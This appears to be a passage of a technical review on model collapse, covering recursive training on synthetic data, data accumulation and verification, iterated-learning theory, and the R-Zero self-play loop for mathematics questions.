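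In one version of the experiment, later models trained only on synthetic text. The article describes the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with the first model's perplexity of 34. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on collapse, describes the results in a 2023 draft of the paper as an initial rise followed by a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model. In the other version of the experiment, the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and performance fell only slightly.

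Later models generated more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalizing repetition did not help, and perplexity roughly doubled.

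Part of the narrowing probably came from beam search, which the researchers used to generate the text. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling from the whole distribution. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods over-represent common text even if the model has learned the original distribution perfectly.

### Replacing or accumulating data

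Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* whether collapse depends on discarding old data. They used TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each generation, they trained a new model from scratch and had it write a dataset as large as the original. They then either replaced the previous data with the new stories or kept both.

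The table shows the loss on held-out original stories, measured as the average negative log-likelihood per token. Temperature controls how random the generated text is, and a low temperature favours the most likely words.

| Model | 1st generation | 4th, accumulated | 4th, replaced | 4th, replaced with a larger dataset | 10th, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters) | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
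| Same, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 (126 million parameters) | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested | not tested |

Replacing the original stories with generated text for ten generations raised the small GPT-2 model's perplexity from about 6 to about 18. Low-temperature text made the damage far worse, but only when it replaced the original stories. The models trained on accumulated data improved slightly, probably because they had more text and more training steps. But the amount of text does not explain the whole difference, since training on an equally large synthetic dataset still raised the loss to 2.18.

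Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, extending an earlier proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. Each generation fits a line (or its equivalent in d dimensions) to T data points, then uses the fit to generate new labels for the same inputs, with fresh random noise of variance σ². Let c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), which is the first model's expected squared error. After n generations, the error is

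replaced: c × n

accumulated: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always below c × π²/6, or about 1.64c

When new data replace old, each model inherits its predecessor's error and adds new noise of the same size. The noise is independent across generations, so the variances add and the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations, n. When data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise moves the fit only 1/i as far. That batch adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error, and the sum of these contributions approaches a finite limit.

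If a purely synthetic dataset grows at the same rate as the accumulated one, generation i adds c/i to the error, and the total grows slowly but without limit. After 100 generations, the error is 100c if new data replaces old, about 5.2c with the growing synthetic dataset, and about 1.6c with accumulation.

Rare cases can disappear even when the average error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The last model could still reconstruct glasses when given a photograph that contained them, so it had not lost the ability to represent them.

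### The dispute over definitions and realism

Schaeffer and colleagues drew their eight definitions of model collapse from 28 papers. Some definitions concern rising error, others the shape of the distribution, and one the declining value of additional data. The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. For example, one group found that a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted the increase as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error stayed bounded.

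The theorem about normal distributions shows how easily the definitions get mixed up. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance vanishes and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the mean shifts randomly from one generation to the next, not because the tails are lost. With 100 samples per generation and the corrected variance estimate, the expected squared distance between the original and current means equals the original variance after 100 generations.

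Their other objection concerns realism. Developers of leading models use more computing power and data for each new model, and filter the data better. Synthetic text joins older text instead of replacing it, although the share of human text falls. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare data, but expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They say it is unclear how much rare data models will lose, or how quickly.

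They also argue that complete collapse would take a very long time. For the counting model, the expected number of generations until only one event remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. They calculate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing complete collapse. This reasoning does not apply to the rarest events, because an event expected once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next one, however large the datasets are.

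*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* defines collapse by the probability that a single sequence of models ends up far from the truth. It rejects definitions based on average error because developers train only one sequence, which the average may not describe. For example, when a normal distribution is repeatedly fitted to its own samples, the variance averaged over many sequences can stay constant while almost every sequence loses variety.

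Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) replied in a paper with the same short title, *Position*. They accept that the most catastrophic results often come from unrealistic experiments, but argue that the loss of rare data would still be most harmful to communities with little text online or little money for computing. Using a theoretical model, they estimate that cutting the error tenfold normally takes ten times as much data, but a hundred times as much if 10% of the data is synthetic. They acknowledge that the model may be pessimistic.

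*Context Collapse* summarises theoretical work on "strong model collapse", which found that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the regression result, because an error can stop falling and still remain bounded.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues designed an experiment to meet several of the realism conditions. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models in six stages, adding the same amount of new human text each time, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. With fewer than six stages, they could not reliably observe collapse. But their design is harsher than accumulation because the latest model's rewrites replace all the older text at every stage.

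Their remedy changes the training loss to ignore any token to which the model already gives a high probability, such as 0.9. Model-written text contains many such tokens, so ignoring them reduces how much the model reinforces its own predictions. With this loss, the models could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed.

### Choosing the outputs people prefer

In practice, people often publish only the outputs they like, and these are the ones that later models train on. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this kind of selection. A user sees K outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the user's reward for output x. The next model trains only on the chosen outputs. If K is very large, the distribution after t rounds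 is

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x))

This is the best policy under a KL penalty like the one in the picture-description game, with weight β = 1/t. Each round of selection therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, even though the model only imitates the chosen outputs and never receives a reward.

Suppose an image generator starts out producing seascapes and city scenes equally often, and the reward for a seascape is 0.1 higher than for a city scene. A user who compared one of each would choose the seascape only 52.5% of the time. After 50 rounds with very large K, the model would produce about 148 seascapes for every city scene.

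Ferbach and colleagues prove that the reward approaches its maximum while its variance falls to zero. Only outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions relative to one another. If users liked seascapes and city scenes equally, both would remain. The proof does not account for sampling error, which would cause some loss even among equally rewarded outputs. When each round also includes real data, the average reward still rises above its starting level, but the model's KL divergence from the original distribution stays bounded.

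*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the narrowing in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The model produced more and more aeroplanes, which were the most preferred class.

Accumulating data may not prevent this. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines selection that keeps only the samples closest to a target. Variety fell towards zero whether new samples replaced the old ones or were added to them, though more slowly when they were added. The reassuring regression result depends on adding the model's output without such selection. A proposer's reward also favours some problems over others in every round, so it could narrow the range of problems even though the proposer does not train by copying them.

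### Checking outputs with a verifier

Selection can also bring in outside information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a verifier, a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each synthetic example before retraining. In the paper's regression model, the verifier has its own estimate of the true coefficients and accepts an example if its label is close enough to that estimate's prediction.

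Filtering reduces the random error in the model's fit but introduces the verifier's bias. When the starting model is poor, the reduction in error usually outweighs the added bias. Over many rounds, however, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. For instance, if the true slope of a line is 2, the verifier's estimate is 2.1 and the model starts at 1.6, the model improves until it reaches 2 and then gets slightly worse as it moves to 2.1. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it converges to.

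Yi and colleagues found similar early gains in an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a verifier, its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images in the dataset. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly.

Stricter checking can also make a single round of retraining less useful. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study an unbiased verifier that measures each answer's error exactly. When retraining updates only some of the model's parameters, tightening the threshold first lowers the prediction error and then raises it, partly because fewer examples pass. If the model's own mistakes are large compared with the random variation in its answers, the verifier mostly accepts examples that the model already gets right, which do little to correct the mistakes. A gate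 in self-play could have the same weakness if it mainly admits the kinds of problems that the solver has mastered.

### OLMo-2 and code models in 2026

Most of the earlier experiments used very small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them, with no original text mixed in. Each generated text began with 0, 3 or 64 tokens from the original training corpus. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks.

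| Model | Start | After three rounds, 0 tokens | 3 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.9 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 65.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |

The declines were small but occurred in every version. Perplexity on the original corpus rose from 11.0 to between 11.8 and 12.0 for the smaller model, and from 9.6 to between 10.1 and 10.2 for the larger one. The larger model's perplexity had briefly improved to 9.3 after one round without a prompt. Filtering the smaller model's text by perplexity for one round gave average scores between 59.5 and 59.9, none better than the starting model's.

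To check whether the training settings had caused the decline, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on a billion tokens from a real corpus. The smaller model improved to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3, while a round of synthetic text lowered them to 59.7 and 64.5. The variety of the synthetic text, measured by how similar its passages were to one another, did not consistently predict performance, and quality seemed to matter more. GPT-4o preferred the original corpus to the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three.

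Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on knowledge that people build into the prompts and filters. This is plausible, but they tested only simple filtering by perplexity, so their experiment shows that naive self-training fails but not which additions would make it work.

Code allows stronger checks because a computer can compile and run it. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, retrained each of four code models for five rounds, using 5,000 of its own programs per round. They compared no review with two kinds of filter. Fixed checks accepted programs that either compiled or were long enough and not too repetitive. In self-review, the model kept the top-scoring quarter of its programs, scored by either perplexity or its own judgement of whether each was good or bad. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that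 solved a problem in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark. For each kind of filter, it gives the version with the better final score.

| Model | Start | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

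Every model lost more than a third of its starting score under every kind of review. On MBPP+, another programming benchmark, the versions of StarCoder2 and Code Llama with no review did better than the filtered versions in the table. Compilation checks did keep out broken code. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the programs that passed the check ran successfully, compared with 33.4% without review. But the check did not test whether the programs solved the problem.

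Song and colleagues prove that self-review stops working if a model gives all its likely outputs the same score, because filtering by score then leaves the training data unchanged. They observed models moving in this direction, scoring their own programs higher while fewer of the programs were correct. They conclude that stable training needs outside verification.

The benchmark results support this conclusion only in part, since self-review ended with higher HumanEval+ scores than the fixed checks for three of the four models. The comparison was also uneven, because self-review discarded three-quarters of the programs, whereas the compilation check discarded only about a tenth of Qwen2.5-Coder's in the last round. Neither filter tested the programs against known correct outputs, so the experiment does not show whether a verifier that did so would have prevented the decline.

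## Iterated learning as an explanation of both drift and collapse

In Seeded Iterated Learning, training an agent on a model's output protected the agent's English, but in recursive training the same step made models lose rare cases. Both are forms of iterated learning, which researchers of human language have studied since the late 1990s. Their main finding is that whatever is passed along a chain of learners gradually changes to suit the learners. In 2024, Smith, Kirby and two other researchers from this field proposed in a letter to *Nature*, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, that the same theory could explain model collapse.

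### Languages passed from learner to learner

Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reviews the early computer simulations of iterated learning. Each agent learned to pair strings of letters with meanings by studying a sample of the previous agent's usage, then produced a sample for the next agent. The first language was random, but later ones became compositional, meaning that parts of a string stood for parts of its meaning. English is compositional, so a reader can understand the phrase "cyan pentagon" without having seen it before.

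Kirby attributes the change to a bottleneck. Each learner hears only part of the language and has to guess the rest. A random label survives only if every learner happens to hear it, but a learner can reconstruct a regular pattern from a few examples. Up to a point, the less the simulated learners heard, the faster compositional structure appeared.

Chains of people gave a different result. In a 2008 experiment, participants learned invented words for 27 scenes that combined three colours, three shapes and three movements. Each participant saw about half of the words and then named all 27 scenes, and the next participant learned from those answers. After ten participants the languages were much easier to learn, but mainly because they had lost most of their words, with some left with as few as two.

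In a later experiment, pairs of participants learned a language and used it in a communication game before passing it on. These languages did become compositional: one part of each word described a scene's shape and another its texture. When the same pair kept playing and no new learners joined, the original random words hardly changed. In these experiments, learning made a language simpler, communication kept it informative, and compositional structure emerged only when both were present.

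### The theorem of Griffiths and Kalish

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, calculated where such a chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule. All learners start with the same prior probability P(h) for each possible language h. After hearing data d, a learner computes

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

and picks a language at random according to these posterior probabilities. The learner then speaks that language to the next one. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the probability of a learner speaking h approaches P(h), whatever the first learner heard, provided the chain can move between all the languages. The original data enter the chain only once, but the prior influences every learner.

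Suppose that language A has a prior of 0.7 and language B a prior of 0.3, and that the two never use the same sentence for the same situation. Each learner hears one sentence. It matches the speaker's language 90% of the time and the other language 10% of the time. The probability the learner gives to A is then

after an A sentence: (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.95

after a B sentence: (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.21

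On average over the two kinds of sentence, a learner taught by an A speaker switches to B with probability 0.12, and a learner taught by a B speaker switches to A with probability 0.28. The shares stop changing when equal numbers switch each way, so A's long-run share is 0.28 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.7, which equals its prior probability. If the first speaker speaks B, the chance that the learner speaks A is 28% after one step, 65% after five and almost 70% after ten.

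An experiment with people shows a similar loss of the starting point. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes how the first participant saw 20 points scattered around a downward-sloping line and redrew them from memory for the next participant. After nine rounds, the points lay around an upward-sloping line, apparently because people expect two quantities to rise together.

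The theorem assumes that every learner receives the same amount of data. Chazelle and Wang prove that if the amount instead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generations, and the number of possible languages is finite, a chain can preserve its original language with any desired probability short of certainty. For a continuous quantity, such as the mean of a normal distribution, they show that growth roughly in proportion to the number of generations is enough.

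A chain of learners can forget the original data without losing variety. In the chain above, B keeps returning in about three generations out of ten, whereas in the counting model of collapse a lost event can never return. The theorem excludes such permanent losses, and it predicts narrow output only if the learners' prior is narrow.

### Learners that pick the most probable language

The result changes if learners always pick the language with the highest posterior probability. In the same example, a learner who hears a B sentence gives A a probability of 0.21 and therefore picks B. Each learner picks the language that matches the one sentence it heard, so the chain switches 10% of the time in either direction and spends half its time in each language. This holds for any prior on A between 0.5 and 0.9.

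The preference for A has a much larger effect when some data are uninformative. Suppose the two languages use the same sentence in half of all situations. A learner who hears a shared sentence can rely only on the prior, so it always picks A. A learner taught by a B speaker then picks A 55% of the time, while one taught by an A speaker picks B only 5% of the time.

| Learners | A's long-run share, no shared sentences | A's long-run share, half the sentences shared |
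|---|---|---|
| Pick at random from the posterior | 70% | 70% |
| Pick the most probable language | 50% | 92% |

The 92% would be the same if A's prior were 0.51, so a very slight preference can dominate. Kirby reports the same pattern in a model of regular and irregular word forms, where the strength of the learners' bias made no difference but a smaller sample increased the bias's effect. Language models may be closer to this case than to the theorem. Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis, and developers often generate text at low temperature, which also favors the most probable outputs.

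### Bias amplification in language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues apply the theory to language models that learn from their own output. They prove that a chain of learners who pick the most probable hypothesis converges to a peak of the prior. Their result must depend on further conditions, because in the two-language example such learners keep switching as long as there is noise. Ren and colleagues also add an interaction phase, a task or filter that rules out some hypotheses before each learner teaches the next. The chain then converges to a peak among the remaining hypotheses.

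In one test, a model saw which combinations of five objects turned on a light, guessed a rule and wrote new examples for the next copy of itself. All the learning took place in the prompt. To introduce a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the generations, the models increasingly settled on rules in which the screen did not turn on the light, especially when the examples gave weaker evidence.

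With an older version of GPT-3.5, the last generation's rule explained on average only 4.8 of the eight original examples. When an outside program checked each rule against those examples, the average rose to 7.7. But the check did not reduce the bias. In all four models tested, the share of chains that settled on the screen being off was at least as high with the check as without it, because the eight examples fit both that rule and at least one other.

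In a second experiment, a model invented acronyms, starting from sets in which 10% to 50% of the acronyms were common English words. After repeated imitation, common words made up 44% of the output in the chain that started at 10% and at least 92% in the other chains. A filter that passed on only unusual acronyms limited the share to between 22% and 50%, which was still above the starting level in three of the five chains.

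Ren and colleagues also trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) for several rounds on pairs of its own answers, with a judge model choosing the more helpful one. The answers became steadily longer. Instructing the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth and kept most of the helpfulness, though a stronger instruction made the answers less helpful. This experiment is closer to reward training than the others, but the judge was also a language model and may itself have favoured longer answers, so the growth need not have come from the trained model's prior.

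### A test of five predictions about collapse

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked whether the theory can predict which parts of a language disappear first. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, over ten generations of 50,000 passages. Every generation learned from its predecessor's text but started from the same base model, so each learner had the same prior, as in the theorem. They ran each version five times.

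They made five predictions:

- Rare constructions disappear before common ones, at rates that follow a curve measured in people.
- Irregular word forms become regular.
- Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappear before basic sentence patterns.
- Systematicity, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, first rises and then falls unless a filter selects text that communicates well.
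- The distribution of words narrows.

To test the fourth prediction, the researchers compared three conditions: no filter, a random 70% of the passages, and the 70% that a larger model rated best. The larger model judged whether each passage was coherent and whether a reader could summarise it and answer questions about it. The table shows the results for Llama 2. In the sentence-meaning test, the model has to turn new sentences into logical formulas.

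| Measure | Start | Generation 10, no filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Sentence-meaning test | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Without a filter, systematicity rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. The models began to write "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation and occasionally "goed" by the tenth. Active vocabulary fell from about 28,400 words to 14,200.

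Guo and colleagues report that all five predictions succeeded, but the results are more mixed. They expected random filtering to slow collapse somewhat, but it made no detectable difference. The quality filter slowed the spread of regular forms and the loss of vocabulary without stopping either. According to one summary of the theory, basic sentence patterns should disappear before word-form constructions such as comparatives, but the opposite happened. They also treat a falling Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply word frequency drops from common words to rare ones, as a sign of narrowing. By itself, a lower exponent means that the model uses its words more evenly, so the shrinking vocabulary is better evidence of narrowing.

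Guo and colleagues consider the rise and fall in systematicity unique to the theory. A simpler explanation for the rise is that the first generations cleaned up inconsistencies in the human text. To exclude this, they repeated the experiment with an artificial, perfectly regular starting text. Systematicity still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is no larger than typical differences between runs. Moreover, the prediction of a rise and fall comes from Kirby's experiments on learning and communication, not from the theorem, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the steady amplification in Ren and colleagues' account would not produce this pattern.

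The quality filter's success also has a simpler explanation, which is that the filter used a larger model from outside the chain as its judge and so brought in outside information, as a verifier does. Replacing that model with one from a different family gave almost the same result, so the filter probably wasn't just selecting text that resembled the judge's own. But neither judge had to act on what it read, unlike the participants in Kirby's communication game.

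### Why imitation preserved English but lost rare cases

Iterated learning suggests a common explanation for the two opposite results. Imitation passes on patterns a learner picks up easily and tends to drop the rest. In the translation game, much of the unwanted change was irregular, such as stray words and rows of full stops, while ordinary English was already easy for the pretrained student to learn. In recursive training, the material worth keeping includes rare forms such as "wrung", which a learner is likely to miss or replace with a more regular form.

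Seeded Iterated Learning removed drift but also seems to have narrowed the agent's English towards common phrasing. Ren and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. Amplifying a model's slight preference for one hypothesis over another removes the less preferred one, which helps if that one is bad but loses something worth keeping if both are good.

But this explanation leaves out the reward. In the translation game, the teachers returned to the German task in every cycle, so they would have received less reward if their messages had lost necessary information. Recursive training has no such step. Kirby's two experiments with people differed in the same way. Learners who played no communication game lost most of their words, while those who played one kept the distinctions they needed. In the translation game, the task helps explain why the messages stayed informative, and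 imitation by a pretrained student helps explain why they stayed close to English.

Lu and colleagues' toy game suggests that some of the filtering happens before the student learns anything, when the teacher chooses its most probable words. The same preference for likely words is harmful in recursive training. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the final share of regular verb forms from 81% to 92%.

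Drift that follows a regular pattern should be harder to remove. An agent that always says "punk" for "child" is following a simple rule, and in the two-message signalling game the reversed code is as simple as the original. Imitation would remove such a code only if the student's earlier training made it resist the new meaning. A general preference for easy patterns also doesn't explain why Seeded Iterated Learning did worse than reward training alone when Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the translation game with transformers.

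In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) instead say that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, that Seeded Iterated Learning helps bridge this gap, and that ignoring the gap risks model collapse. But the gap can't be the whole cause, because ideal Bayesian learners also forget the original data.

Zhu and Griffiths made use of this forgetting in an experiment with GPT-4. They showed it the results of ten coin flips, asked it to predict the next hundred, and used its answer to generate ten new flips for the next round. Each chain of rounds began with a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. After 12 rounds, most of GPT-4's estimates were close to 0% or 100%. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this pattern as its prior belief about coins. No training took place, so the model could not degrade, but the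 chains still lost the information they started with.

### Learners that are not Bayesian and proposers that earn rewards

A chain can amplify the biases of neural networks even if they do not follow Bayes' rule. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of ten simple networks each. The networks learned monotone quantifiers, such as "at least three", which stays true as the number grows, more easily than ones such as "an even number of". From random starting points, the chains came to produce monotone quantifiers. However, the networks lack a known prior from which to calculate the end point. Guo and colleagues therefore call their use of the theory a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

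Reward is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem to self-play. A learner in the chain adopts the language that best fits its prior and the data, and nobody scores the result. A proposer instead learns from a reward, which may favour problems it would rarely have written at first. If all its problems earn the same reward, the reward does not pull it towards familiar patterns, whereas imitation would in every generation.

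Ren and colleagues' interaction phase comes closer, because it combines a learner's bias with an outside test. But that test only filters hypotheses, whereas a reward for difficulty keeps pushing the proposer in one direction. Iterated learning therefore gives a reason to expect narrowing if a self-play system adds an imitation step, such as fine-tuning the proposer on its own accepted problems. It does not predict which problems a proposer will write when it is trained only with the reward.

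## R-Zero: a model that writes and answers its own questions

A proposer trained only on a reward drifts towards whatever earns that reward. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the reward depends on how far the solver's answers agree with one another. The training loop uses no human-written problems, interpreter or answer key. Small models got better at mathematics for up to three rounds and then got worse. Meanwhile, their questions became less varied, and more of them had no clear answer.

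### One round of training

R-Zero starts from two copies of the same base model. One is the proposer, which the paper calls the challenger, and the other is the solver. They have separate parameters and train in turn, with one frozen while the other learns. Each round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes mathematics questions. Its prompt asks for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.
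2. The solver answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and p is the share of the ten answers that match it.
3. GRPO updates the proposer, using a reward based on p.
4. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. A question enters the training data only if between three and seven answers match the label.
5. GRPO updates the solver on these questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.

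The proposer's reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − repetition penalty)

which is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. To calculate the penalty, the program groups questions with similar wording, as measured by BLEU, and subtracts each group's share of the batch. If a tenth of the batch consists of near-copies of one question, each copy loses 0.1 and can still earn up to 0.9.

The penalty helps, since removing it lowered the solver's average mathematics score from 48.06 to 45.76. But *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the penalty compares only the wording of questions within the current batch. A proposer can therefore reuse last round's questions, or keep testing the same skill in new words, without losing any reward.

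### Ambiguous questions and hard questions

Huang and colleagues chose this reward because of a result about how much a solver can still learn from a question:

KL(solver‖best solver) ≥ p(1 − p) / 2β²

Here β is a constant that sets the strength of regularisation. The right-hand side is largest at p = ½, so the solver should learn the most from questions it gets right half the time. In this argument p is the probability of a correct answer, but R-Zero measures agreement among the solver's answers. The two are equal only if the question has one right answer and the majority answer is correct.

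The table shows the difference for five questions with eight sampled answers each, before any repetition penalty.

| Question | Answers | p | Reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 + 25? | 42 eight times | 1 | 0 | Right |
| What is the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13? | 9 four times, four different wrong answers | 0.5 | 1 | Right |
| In how many ways can six people sit around a table? | 120 four times, 720 four times | 0.5 | 1 | Depends on how the program breaks the tie |
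| A hard question with a tempting mistake | The same wrong answer five times, the right one three times | 0.625 | 0.75 | Wrong |
| How long does a train take to reach the next town? (no speed given) | Eight different answers | 0.125 | 0.25 | Arbitrary |

The seating question is ambiguous because the answer is 120 if rotating everyone by one seat counts as the same arrangement, and 720 if it does not. It gets the same reward as the remainder question, which is hard but well posed, and a higher reward than the hard question with the tempting mistake.

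Both questions also affect the size of the solver's updates in the same way. If the answers split evenly again during solver training, GRPO gives an advantage of 1 to each answer that matches the label and −1 to the others. This makes correct arithmetic more likely on the remainder question, but on the seating question it makes one reading of the sentence more likely without improving the solver's counting.

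Huang and colleagues argue that the filter in step 4 also acts as quality control, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or has no answer. The filter would remove the train question but keep the seating question. Pu and colleagues tested a self-consistency reward behind a gate that runs each problem as a program, whereas R-Zero's filter relies entirely on the solver's votes.

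*Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol, a model from OpenAI, to judge the validity of 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Filtering by agreement increased the share of invalid questions, probably because clear questions more often produce near-unanimous answers and the filter discards them as too easy.

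### Scores and labels by round

The table shows the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. In the second row, a single model with two prompts plays both roles.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.12 | 46.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, one model in both roles | 42.58 | 47.31 | 46.95 | 45.57 | 43.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 | not reported |
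| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 | not reported |

For Qwen3-4B, most of the improvement came in the first round. A solver trained on questions from the untrained proposer reached 44.36, so some of the improvement did not require training the proposer. Training it added another 3.7 points. Even after the drop in round 4, the solver scored about four points higher than at the start. The first rounds also helped later training, since a model trained with R-Zero and then on labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the labelled problems alone.

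Smaller models declined sooner. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the third. Using one model for both roles also made the decline start earlier.

The labels became less accurate long before the scores fell. Huang and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to check what share of the majority answers were correct.

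| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 70.6% | 53.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| 1.7B | 69.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% | 45.2% |
| 4B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| 4B, one model in both roles | 63.4% | 46.6% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

A separate check with GPT-4o on 200 questions per round gave higher figures of 79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds. Both checks use another model's answer as the correct one. An ambiguous question has no single correct answer, so some of the labels counted as wrong may be reasonable.

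The same problem affects the evidence that the questions became harder. The solver from round 1 matched GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's. Huang and colleagues conclude that difficulty rose, but a growing share of ambiguous questions would produce the same decline. The untrained base model showed no steady trend. Its agreement with GPT-4o was 48%, 52.5% and 44% over the three rounds.

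Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause of the falling scores. The 0.6B model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. They suggest that a more fundamental cause may be model collapse, in which the solver loses variety or amplifies its own biases as it trains on its own data.

Their comparison shows that no single level of accuracy triggers the decline, but a larger model may tolerate more errors. *Questioning the Questions* tested the effect of bad questions more directly by training Qwen3-4B on matched sets of original and repaired questions. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the final average was 49.91 with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the originals. Invalid questions therefore caused at least part of the damage.

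The model-collapse explanation remains untested. R-Zero's solver learns to repeat its own most common answer, rather than to imitate whole passages as the models in recursive training do. Training it this way resembles repeatedly selecting preferred outputs, which also narrows a model's output even without copying errors.

### Fewer kinds of question, then longer ones

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), whose team included R-Zero's first two authors, tracked the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. The variety score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then began to rise again.

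The recovery coincided with a sharp increase in question length. A 20-word question contains 19 pairs of neighbouring words and a 200-word question contains 199, so longer questions tend to include more distinct pairs even if they cover the same topics. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the recovery as a side effect of length. A count of distinct words was similarly misleading in the translation game.

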